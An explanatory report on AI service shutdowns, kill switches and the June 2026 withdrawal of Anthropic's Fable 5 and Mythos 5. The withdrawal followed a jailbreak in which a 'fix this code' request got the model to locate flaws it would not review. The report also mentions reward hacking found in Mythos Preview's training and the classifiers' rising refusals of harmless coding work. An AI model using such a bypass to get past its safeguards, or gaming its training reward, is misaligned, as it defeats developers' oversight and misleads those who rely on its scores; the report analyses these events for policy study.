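# Can cutting off access to AI models slow frontier AI development? What shutdowns and kill switches achieve

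## What can be switched off in an AI service, and who can do it?

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their most capable AI models on computers they own or rent, and customers use them over the internet without receiving a copy. Whoever runs the computers can therefore refuse a request, close an account or take a model out of service, and a government with authority over the company can order it to do so. In June 2026, the United States government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), to comply, the company had to disable both models for every customer, while its other models stayed in service.

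People often call this kind of power a kill switch. A legal explainer on Mondaq, a website that carries law firms' articles, applies the term to any technical means of preventing access to technology, which would include suspending a single account. In a narrower and more useful sense, a kill switch is a prepared means of stopping a running AI system quickly, together with the authority to use it.

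Some people want the power to shut down AI services in order to stop a system that is doing harm. Others hope that shutdowns will slow frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. But a shutdown can end a service within hours and still leave the company free to train its next model. A measure that does slow development may not interrupt service for any customer.

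### From a request to the weights

A trained AI model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers that determine what output it gives for an input. During training, a long computation, the developer feeds in text and other data and adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the outputs. Inference uses the finished weights to produce outputs. It does not change the weights, so the same files can serve one user or millions.

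A shop might use a program that drafts replies to customers' emails with Claude, Anthropic's model. The program sends each email, along with instructions and a key that identifies the shop's account, to an endpoint, the network address where the service accepts requests. The service then checks the key. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the controls at four large vendors (Amazon's Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI) and found that all four can grant or refuse access to a whole account and have some means of limiting use by region. They also set quotas. Anthropic's lowest tier allowed 50 requests a minute and its fourth tier 4,000, so a vendor can limit a customer's use without cutting it off. Access denial means refusing a whole class of users while others keep the model. In June 2026 Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so an order about some users led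 to a withdrawal for all of them.

If the key passes, the service routes the request to a group of servers that have the weights loaded. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a technical account of some faults in the service, describes this stage in unusual detail. Anthropic offered Claude through its own endpoint and through the clouds of Amazon and Google, on three makes of chip. Each model was too large for one chip, so the company spread it over tens of chips or more. The single model the shop appears to use is therefore a large number of identical copies in several companies' buildings.

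The chips work out the reply piece by piece and send it back. At that point the model has only produced text. The legal scholar Perez (2026) stresses in *The Law of Stop* that output turns into action only through the program that receives it, in this case the shop's own software, which holds the password to the mail account. Stopping the model does not stop that program, cancel instructions it has already issued, or recall an email it has already sent.

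### Six places to stop it

An AI service has at least six points where someone can intervene, and some interventions stop much more than others.

| Place | Who can act there | What stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's account | The developer, or the reseller that sold the access | That customer's requests | Everyone else's service, and the customer's own program |
| The endpoint | The developer | All outside requests to the model through the developer's own address | Resellers' copies, internal use, training |
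| A cloud reseller | The reseller | Requests to the model through that cloud | The developer's own endpoint, other clouds, internal use |
| The developer's internal use | The developer's management | Work that staff and automated systems do with that model | The public service, work with other models, research by people |
| The training run | The developer, or the owner of the computers it rents | The making of new weights | Existing models, and other experiments |
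| The data centre | Its operator, or the electricity supplier | All training and inference in the building | Copies elsewhere, and the effects of earlier outputs |

Switching off the item in one row of the table does not switch off the item in the next. A developer that closes its own endpoint still has to stop access through resellers, and may need them to act. According to AWS's *Data protection*, part of the documentation for Amazon's Bedrock service, after a developer delivers a model, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts run by Amazon's own team. There is one account per developer in each region, and the developer has no access to it. Under that arrangement, Amazon has to turn the model off on Bedrock.

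The customer has little say at any of these places. Anthropic's standard terms, quoted in the explainer on Mondaq, let the company suspend a service if the law prohibits it or if the cost of providing it rises materially, and they exclude liability for the consequences. Having the servers in Britain does not help a British firm, because the company that runs them can shut the service down from elsewhere.

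Outsiders tend to overlook internal use. Developers use their own models to write code, run tests and help with research on the successors, and they can continue after the public has lost access. The June 2026 order affected some internal use at Anthropic because it covered the company's foreign employees as well as its foreign customers. A company can also halt only part of its internal work. Perez recounts that in August 2026, while developing a model called Astra, OpenAI paused the internal activities with it that did not meet stricter security controls. OpenAI continued developing the model.

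Shutting down the data centre is the bluntest way to switch off an AI service. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper on what an enforced halt would need, describes shutting down AI systems confined to data centres as fairly straightforward technically. The paper expresses much more doubt that anyone could shut down a system that had spread beyond them. Cutting the power also stops unrelated work in the same building, and Perez points out that it may corrupt the logs that investigators would need afterwards.

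All of this assumes a closed model, whose weights stay with the developer and its hosts. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. A person who has the files and enough hardware can run the model without an account or an endpoint, and can keep running it after the developer closes its own service. Ansari notes that a model running on a private machine has no shared point at which anyone could even monitor it. The upper rows of the table therefore don't apply to open-weight models, and only each holder's own hardware can be switched off.

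### Why a withdrawal deletes nothing

When a developer withdraws a model, its servers stop accepting requests for it, but the model's weights remain in storage. The operator may load another model onto the chips. To reverse the withdrawal, staff reload the weights and reopen the endpoint, which takes hours if chips are free and nothing else has to change. Most of the delay usually comes from what the company or the government wants done first. For example, before Anthropic restored the public one of its two withdrawn models worldwide on 1 July 2026, it trained a classifier, a filter that blocks certain requests, to close the disputed loophole.

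A change that has to reach every host can take days. During the faults of 2025, Anthropic deployed a correction to its request routing on 4 September. It had reached all of the company's own platform and Google's cloud by the 16th, and Amazon's by the 18th. This was a routine repair with no same-day deadline, but it gives an idea of how many separate installations a single product can run on.

Developers routinely retire old models, which is physically the same operation as switching them off. Anthropic says its operating costs rise roughly in line with the number of models it offers, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* dates that model's retirement to 5 January 2026, but the company kept the weights and, as an exception to its usual practice, kept the model available. Deleting a model completely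 would mean finding and erasing every copy, including those at the resellers. Anthropic has instead promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases to the public, and of those in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists.

A halted training run is recoverable for a similar reason. Developers save the half-finished weights at intervals as checkpoints. If a run stops, the developer can restart from the latest checkpoint and lose only the computation done since. Developers can also choose to return to an earlier checkpoint. According to Perez, Anthropic rolled back the training of a model called Mythos Preview in February 2026 after finding reward hacking, meaning that the model had learned to collect a high score without doing the task as intended. The company disclosed this only in August, which suggests that outsiders can see little of what happens during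 training. A training pause, a halt to the training of new models, may therefore begin and end without public notice.

### What goes into a new model

Slowing frontier development means delaying the date when someone first has a model of a given capability. A shutdown can do that only by taking away something the developer needs for its next model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI, names three drivers of progress: compute (chips and the equipment around them), algorithmic advances and data. The compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six a year, and training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. All three depend on money from customers and investors, which pays for chips and salaries.

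Controls on hardware may slow progress in algorithms as well as training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers have to run experiments to find out whether an idea works, and those experiments need chips.

Frontier AI development also depends on people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that total staff at the frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast. This judgment is untested, but it is hard to see how it could be badly wrong.

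Existing models also do research work. As of March 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) had found qualitative reports of AI tools performing some tasks that laboratories expect of junior researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that if AI systems could do a top researcher's work at running costs like today's, a single frontier developer's chips could support the equivalent of millions of such researchers, compared with the thousands of people the company now employs. The same paper notes that limits on compute and data could slow progress, as could the tendency of discoveries to become harder as a field matures.

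*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a way to think about how much a developer would lose if it lost this help today. It treats research effort as a mix of human researchers, compute for experiments and inference used in research. Growth in effort is the average growth of the three, weighted by what the developer spends on each, so an input that takes a tenth of the budget contributes a tenth of its own growth rate. The paper finds no data on the share spent on inference used in research. This is a serious gap, because a shutdown that reached internal use would affect that input.

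*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the competition for chips into a simple model. It divides all computing capacity, K, into a share i for serving customers, a share x for capability research and a share s for safety research:

i + x + s = 1

The pace of capability is then research productivity multiplied by √(xK), the square root of the compute that goes into capability research. Quadrupling that compute doubles the pace, and halving it reduces the pace to about 71% of its original value. Because the shares of compute must sum to one, chips that stop serving customers can move to research. A withdrawal may therefore reduce a developer's revenue while freeing hardware for its research. The productivity term represents the help that models give to research. The paper sets it ten times higher once AI surpasses human scientists in every field than at the earlier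 point where AI automates machine-learning engineering. The square root and the factor of ten are assumptions chosen to make the model run, and real laboratories may behave differently.

### Three kinds of delay

A measure may delay one developer, its rivals, or the best model in the world. People who say a shutdown "slowed AI" rarely specify which of these it delayed.

Suppose one developer would reach some level of capability in month 12 and its nearest rival in month 16, a lead of four months. If a measure delays only the leader by two months, the capability first appears in month 14, two months late. If it delays only the leader by six months, the rival gets there first in month 16, so the frontier is delayed by only four months. If it delays only the rival by six months, the capability still appears in month 12, and the leader's lead grows to ten months. A measure that delays only the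 leader therefore delays the frontier by the leader's own delay or its original lead, whichever is smaller.

The example assumes that the two companies do not affect each other, which is doubtful. The withdrawal could speed up a rival that gains the leader's customers and spends the revenue on chips. It could also slow down a rival that had been training its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, a practice called distillation, because the rival would lose access to those outputs.

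A one-month halt can also delay a capability by less than a month. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models installed compute as doubling every six months and research capacity, which is the square root of that compute, as doubling every year. If a developer stops all research for a month while new chips keep arriving, and then gives research the same share of chips as before, it loses a month of work at the early, slower pace and makes it up later at a faster one. Under the model's equations, a capability that was twelve months away arrives about half a month late, and one that was two years away arrives about a week late. If the halt also kept new chips from arriving, the developer would lose the full month.

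## What happened when Anthropic's two strongest models were withdrawn in June 2026?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went to the general public with safeguards that block many hacking-related requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 was a clear improvement, at least on tests. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) cites Anthropic's own scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, which were 80.0% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic took both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline three days after releasing them.

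### From release to return

Officials were already uneasy about who had access to Anthropic's strongest models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces part of the distrust to an earlier version of Mythos, which Anthropic began sharing with a small group of companies in April. The administration approved access for 111 more organisations, and Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan also cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. But a person close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

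The trigger for the withdrawal came from Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and one of its hosts. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to the Treasury Secretary. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

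The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A person at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. That evening, a script run by the software developer Willison (2026) sent "hi" to Fable 5 about once a minute and received its first refusal at 9:59 p.m. The error message included an instruction to switch to Opus 4.8.

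Accounts of the letter also differ. Anthropic described it as a directive to suspend all access by foreign nationals. The wording quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, required Anthropic to apply for an individual licence before it exported or transferred either model to any destination abroad, or to any foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies the document as an "is-informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it now needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official responsible for export controls, used the same term before a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). Lutnick had therefore imposed a licence requirement that took effect at once, but had not legally ordered a shutdown.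 Because Anthropic held no licence and could not sort its users by nationality, the requirement still led to the shutdown that officials had demanded by telephone that afternoon.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday. Herrera and Nolan write that the talks had ended by Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote again, removing the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter. The controls on Fable 5 remained. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Wider access to Mythos 5 was still under discussion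 with officials.

Estimates of how long the withdrawal lasted differ because people count from and to different events. The licence requirement on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. The public was without the model for about 18 to 19 days, and the approved organisations were without Mythos 5 for about two weeks. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog study, dates the return to 3 July, but Anthropic announced on 1 July that access was back. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, since Anthropic had promised only to restore it there as quickly as possible.

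Users lost access to the most capable models but could still use the others, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was also available. On 16 June another Chinese company, Z.ai, announced GLM-5.2 and released the weights the next day.

### Did the bypass give attackers anything new?

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the controls. The fullest public statement of the government's case came from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly his AI czar. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his account. According to Sacks, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had shown a way past Fable 5's guardrails, and Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the fault or pull the model. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic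 had put its consumer product ahead of safety. He also said the administration acted reluctantly and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak (Tom's Hardware, *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*).

The argument depends on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sharing an underlying model. Because they do, only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using the hacking ability that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. A complete bypass of those safeguards would have given that ability to anyone with an account, though a narrow one might give them very little of it.

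Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and described Amazon's method in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers asked Fable 5 to review two kinds of code for security issues: open-source code with publicly known flaws, and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote repairs. Through several manual steps, the researchers turned that output into scripts that tested the repairs. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where the flaws are.

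Anthropic replied with its own tests. It says Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified for Amazon. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tried could produce the same demonstration, and it lists eight, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If these results are right, an attacker could have got everything in Amazon's report from models that were still available, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7.

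Anthropic ran these tests itself to answer a charge against its own product, and they have little independent support. Moussouris agreed in remarks to TechCrunch that other models could find the bugs in the report, and added that many needed no bypass because they would not refuse the plain request (Emerging Pictures, *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*). Her view carries some weight because she had read the report, and thought she was the only outside expert who had. But Anthropic chose her to read it, and she published an assessment of the report without describing any attempt to rerun the tests.

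The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, the earlier version of Mythos, on a simulated multi-step cyberattack. According to Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten tries and Mythos Preview in three. Ten tries are too few for a difference of one to mean much. The result does suggest that at least one rival was close to Anthropic's unrestricted model of the spring, but it is not direct evidence about Fable 5 under the bypass.

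Even if Anthropic reported its tests honestly, they cannot show whether Fable 5, asked in the same way as in Amazon's report, would solve problems that only a Mythos-class model can. The code in that report contained flaws that were already public or that the researchers had planted, and weaker models could find them. Anthropic therefore has good grounds for saying that the report showed no ability special to Mythos, but weaker grounds for saying that the technique could not elicit one.

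The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposed an experiment to settle whether the bypass was dangerous. Participants would attack real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not exploit. They would not know where the flaw was. Some would use Fable 5 with the Amazon technique, and others would use the weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did better, the bypass was dangerous. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, as the body that makes such assessments. Without a published assessment, outsiders cannot check whether officials had found something beyond Amazon's report.

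### Whom the order kept from what

If the government was right about the danger, the withdrawal did achieve something, because for 18 days nobody could use the bypass on Fable 5 through any public service. That protection came from Anthropic's decision to shut the model down for everyone. If the company had been able to separate foreign users from Americans, an American criminal could have kept the model and the bypass while a British hospital's security team lost both. Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries on its own, according to Axios, so much of the added restriction from the licence requirement fell on allies and on foreigners living in the United States.

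Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, which also fits poorly with a worry about one jailbreak. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick referred to "diversion risks", the danger that a product ends up with someone other than the approved recipient. That concern is about who holds a powerful model, and it matches the earlier quarrel over the expanding list of partners. An administration official had also told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government first, so that the government could make sure its own defences were ready. This sequence of events suggests that the government was trying to control how fast a new level of hacking ability spread, and that Amazon's report gave it the occasion to act. Officials did not say so publicly.

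Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, opposed the order but granted that an export control can buy time. How much time depends on how quickly others catch up. He pointed out that two Chinese companies released comparable open-weight models within days of the withdrawal, but conceded that this did not prove they had matched Mythos.

Security professionals objected that the order would disarm defenders. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, organised an open letter asking the administration to reverse it. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatures on Sunday evening, two days after the withdrawal, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported nearly 150 by Tuesday. According to Kahn's *'Fix this code'* (2026), the signatories argued that Mythos-class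 models are very good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws. They said that AI systems had been doing this work at superhuman levels since the previous year, and that defenders already used other models for it, including open ones.

If other models are nearly as good, attackers gained little from Fable 5, but defenders also lost little when it was withdrawn. The letter is therefore more convincing when it argues that the order made no difference to attackers than when it argues that the order seriously harmed defenders. The number of signatures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the signatory Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report. Opinion was more divided outside the security profession. The law firm Steptoe notes that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, called the models' reach into federal and financial systems very concerning and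 said he agreed with the administration.

No one seems to have counted the repairs that defenders failed to make during the withdrawal. By late May, according to Krikorian, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 bugs in 281 open-source projects, and their maintainers had patched 97. Patching was slow because a person has to check each report and write or approve each repair. With about 1,500 disclosed bugs still waiting, a two-week break in finding new ones probably did limited harm, though a defender who was using the model to write repairs would have lost more.

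### The new classifier and what it cost

Anthropic's main technical concession was a new classifier. Fable 5's classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen both users' requests and the model's output, and they sometimes block harmless material or miss dangerous material. Anthropic therefore sets them to block a range of requests that are probably harmless, called the safety margin, so that a dangerous request has to look very innocent to get through. Fable 5's margin was unusually wide from the start. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique had got requests within the margin past the classifiers, but no dangerous ones.

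The new classifier targets the behaviour in Amazon's report. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. This is the company's own figure for one specific technique, and a blocked attacker can try other wording. Even the same technique might eventually succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). This is only a rough guide, because attempts are unlikely to be independent and repeated failures might draw attention to the account.

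Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This is the closest thing to an outside check on the change, though it reached the public through Anthropic. It is also awkward for the government, because its own testers also praised the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter.

The new classifier makes Fable 5 refuse harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic admits this but gives no rate. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defence, because a defender's request to repair code looks the same as an attacker's. Much of her prediction held, since Anthropic blocked the technique by having Fable 5 turn away more people who wanted their code repaired. Opus 4.8 still answers the blocked requests, including those from attackers,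 and Anthropic's own tests showed that it could find the same flaws.

It is unclear whether the withdrawal itself produced this change or whether the threat of it would have been enough. Anthropic knew of Amazon's finding before the government acted and regarded the matter as minor. When the telephone call came, the company argued its case and kept the model up. Eighteen days after the letter, it had a classifier that targeted behaviour it still described as routine defensive work and that made its product more irritating to use. It seems unlikely that Anthropic would have accepted that trade-off in June without facing a licence requirement. But it updates its classifiers regularly and might have narrowed the gap later in a way that bothered users less.

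The episode was not a fair test of whether a threat alone would work. Ninety minutes is long enough to switch a model off but far too short to train and test a new classifier, and only about four hours passed between the call and the letter. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the fault or pause access, which implies that officials would have accepted a prompt promise. A deadline of two or three weeks might have produced the same classifier without interrupting the service. But the bypass would have stayed open in the meantime, which anyone who believed Sacks's description of it would have found unacceptable.

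The company also promised government testers earlier access to its most advanced models, a share of its computing capacity for their research, and rapid notice of serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how little effort is needed to turn it into an attack, and how easily others can discover it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, but close to the maximum on the last, because its three words had appeared in a headline by 15 June.

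According to *Quantitative Analysis*, the government also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied, though its chief executive complained publicly. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models. Companies probably take a threat more seriously once the government has carried one out, so the withdrawal may have had its largest effect on those that never received a letter.

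### What users did for 18 days

There are no good data on how much work stopped or where most of Fable 5's users went. Several partial measurements together suggest that the disruption was small.

The most detailed traffic figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models from different vendors. *Quantitative Analysis* calculated each vendor's weekly share of prompt tokens, the pieces of text that users send in, during June. The table compares the week of Fable 5's release, when it was available for about half the time, with the last full week of the withdrawal.

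| Vendor | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| DeepSeek | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| MiniMax | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| Xiaomi | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| Tencent | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |
| Google | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| OpenAI | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |

The blog's figures do not establish its conclusion that GLM took Anthropic's share. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 four days after the withdrawal, at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and a cheap and capable new model would have drawn traffic in any case. MiniMax lost more of its share than Anthropic did, though none of its models had been withdrawn. Z.ai's starting point of zero is also doubtful, because the blog's own daily figures for the older GLM-5.1 come to between 1% and 2% of OpenRouter's traffic in early June. Anthropic's traffic on OpenRouter fell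 by about 5%, from 5.95 trillion tokens to 5.63 trillion, but this was still more than the roughly 4.6 trillion it had handled at the start of June, in the week before Fable 5 launched.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* comes closer to measuring the effect on work. It uses the withdrawal as a natural experiment on pull requests, the changes that developers propose to a shared body of code. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, adds the model's name to a developer's commits (saved changes) by default, so the researchers could see who had switched to and from Fable 5. They compared the change in those developers' pull requests with the change among developers who had not switched. They left out the weekend after the cut-off and the day of the return, because a new pull request on those days might contain code written with the previous model.

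On the paper's measure, the estimated gain from Fable 5 was −1.1 points (range −3.1 to +0.9), or 0.0 (−2.5 to +2.5) when each developer was given equal weight. These ranges rule out a gain of more than about 2.5 points, despite the gap of nearly 11 points on SWE-Bench Pro. The comparison is strong because any other explanation would need an influence that affected only Fable 5's users, began on 12 June and ended on 1 July. However, it covers only people who program with Claude Code, and they had had three days to learn what the new model could do. The result suggests that ordinary programming carried on much as before, but it does not show how security researchers fared, who were the people most likely to miss the model.

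Business customers mostly stayed. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) tracks payments by American companies. The share paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points to 42.4% in June, while OpenAI's share was almost flat at 39.5%. The index counts every paying company as a customer, however much it spends, so it would not show whether a company kept its subscription but moved half its work elsewhere. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), which uses a different set of card payments, found that Anthropic retook the lead in spending from OpenAI in July. That is consistent with a weak June for Anthropic, but does not show the cause.

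Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the government's decision, but had since rebounded, according to Hammond (2026) in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Low spending on Fable 5 helps explain why the damage was limited. More than two months after its release, the model accounted for only about 11% of what companies in Ramp's data spent on Anthropic's tools. Analysts and investors attributed this to its high price and the ability of older models to handle most business tasks.

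Timing also kept the disruption small. Forrester's *Total Recall* argued in June that few companies could have built Fable 5 into their products in three days, and Gartner (2026) also judged the immediate impact limited. These analysts' judgements aren't based on measurements, but the reasoning is sound. A model in service for a year would have been built into many more products, so an outage of the same length could have done far more damage.

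## Does withdrawing a model slow the company that built it?

The June withdrawal cost Anthropic some sales, but it could have delayed the company's next model only by affecting research. It might have done that in four ways. Anthropic might have had less money to spend, and it might have lost data that users would have generated. The chips that served Fable 5 might have moved to research, which would have helped the company. Anthropic's own researchers might also have had to work without the model.

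Only the last of these could plausibly have set Anthropic's research back by days in June, and the order applied to only some of its staff. The halts that OpenAI and Anthropic imposed on themselves later in the summer affected much more of their development work, although the halts took no public model out of service.

### Revenue and investors

AI companies often report revenue as a run rate, which is one month's sales multiplied by twelve. Comparing Anthropic's run rate before and after June would reveal little about the withdrawal, because figures for May and July both leave out the weeks when Fable 5 was missing. Between those dates, Anthropic also launched and relaunched an expensive new model, and Z.ai released a much cheaper competitor. If sales were growing by 10% a month and the withdrawal cut June's sales by 7%, June would still be about 2% above May (1.10 × 0.93 = 1.023), and by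 July the growth would look uninterrupted.

The 7% in that example is a rough estimate of the most that Anthropic lost. In Ramp's data, Fable 5 later made up about 11% of spending on Anthropic's tools. If it would have earned the same share in June, losing it for 18 of the month's 30 days cost at most 6.6% of June's sales, or about 0.5% of a year's. Demand may have been higher just after the launch, but many users could switch to Opus 4.8, which stayed available (National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Losing half a per cent of annual revenue is unlikely to change how many chips a developer orders or how many researchers it hires.

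Investors matter more, because frontier developers spend a great deal of money they have not yet earned. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that the cost of keeping up with the best models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year, and that most frontier laboratories have debt-to-income ratios few other industries would tolerate. A developer in that position has to keep raising larger sums, and would soon fall behind if it could not. The order came at an awkward time for Anthropic, which was preparing to list its shares. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*.

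Even so, investors have to lose a lot of confidence before research slows down. If Anthropic wanted to raise $30 billion, it would have to sell about 3.1% of the company at a valuation of $965 billion, or about 3.5% at a valuation 10% lower. Existing shareholders would be slightly worse off, but the company would still have the $30 billion. Research would slow only if investors refused to provide the money or managers decided to raise less.

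An 18-day withdrawal was unlikely to slow the company, but an indefinite ban might. When Anthropic disabled the models, it argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new deployments by every frontier developer, as Wingrove and Metz report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model gets approval from Trump admin*. Investors would then have had little reason to fund the training of models that nobody could sell. The government also had reason to avoid a prolonged ban, which Rozenshtein pointed out could shake confidence in the entire American AI industry.

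In his letter of 30 June lifting the controls, Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Frenkel and Swanson in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*. Investors in the company now have to allow for a second withdrawal. That probably makes its capital slightly more expensive, but the effect on research would be hard to detect.

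### User data and freed chips

The loss of user data was probably trivial. Developers can learn from what users ask and where a model fails them, but customers who stayed with Anthropic kept sending requests to its other models. The company missed 18 days of watching outsiders use, and try to misuse, its newest model, which would have helped it improve the classifiers more than train a more capable successor.

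Reinforcement learning is an important part of training a frontier model. The model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The model produces the training data itself by attempting these tasks in practice environments that the developer provides, so it can continue to do so without any customers.

Withdrawing a model could speed up work on the next one, because the developer could in principle move the chips that served it to research. The size of the gain depends on how many chips serve customers, how many of those serve the withdrawn model, and whether its users switch to the developer's other models.

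As an illustration, suppose half of a developer's chips serve customers and half do research, and that the withdrawn model accounts for a tenth of the serving, or 5% of all chips. Suppose also, as in the simple model described earlier, that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it. An 18-day withdrawal then has these effects:

| What the model's users do | Share of all chips freed | Increase in research pace | Research time gained |
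|---|---|---|---|
| All leave the company | 5% | 4.9% | 21 hours |
| All move to an older model that needs half as much compute | 2.5% | 2.5% | 11 hours |
| All move to an older model that needs as much compute | None | None | None |

The lower two rows are probably closer to what happened in June, because Anthropic pointed Fable 5's users to Opus 4.8 and kept most of its OpenRouter traffic.

These gains also depend on engineers being able to reassign chips immediately. A large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips, but the chips that serve customers are scattered across many sites. The freed capacity would therefore suit small experiments better than a large run. On Amazon's Bedrock, the models run in accounts that Anthropic cannot access, and capacity freed there may not have returned to Anthropic. The company also had to train and test a new classifier, and it promised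 government testers a share of its computing capacity. Together, these demands could easily have used up whatever capacity the withdrawal freed.

### Who could still use the models at Anthropic

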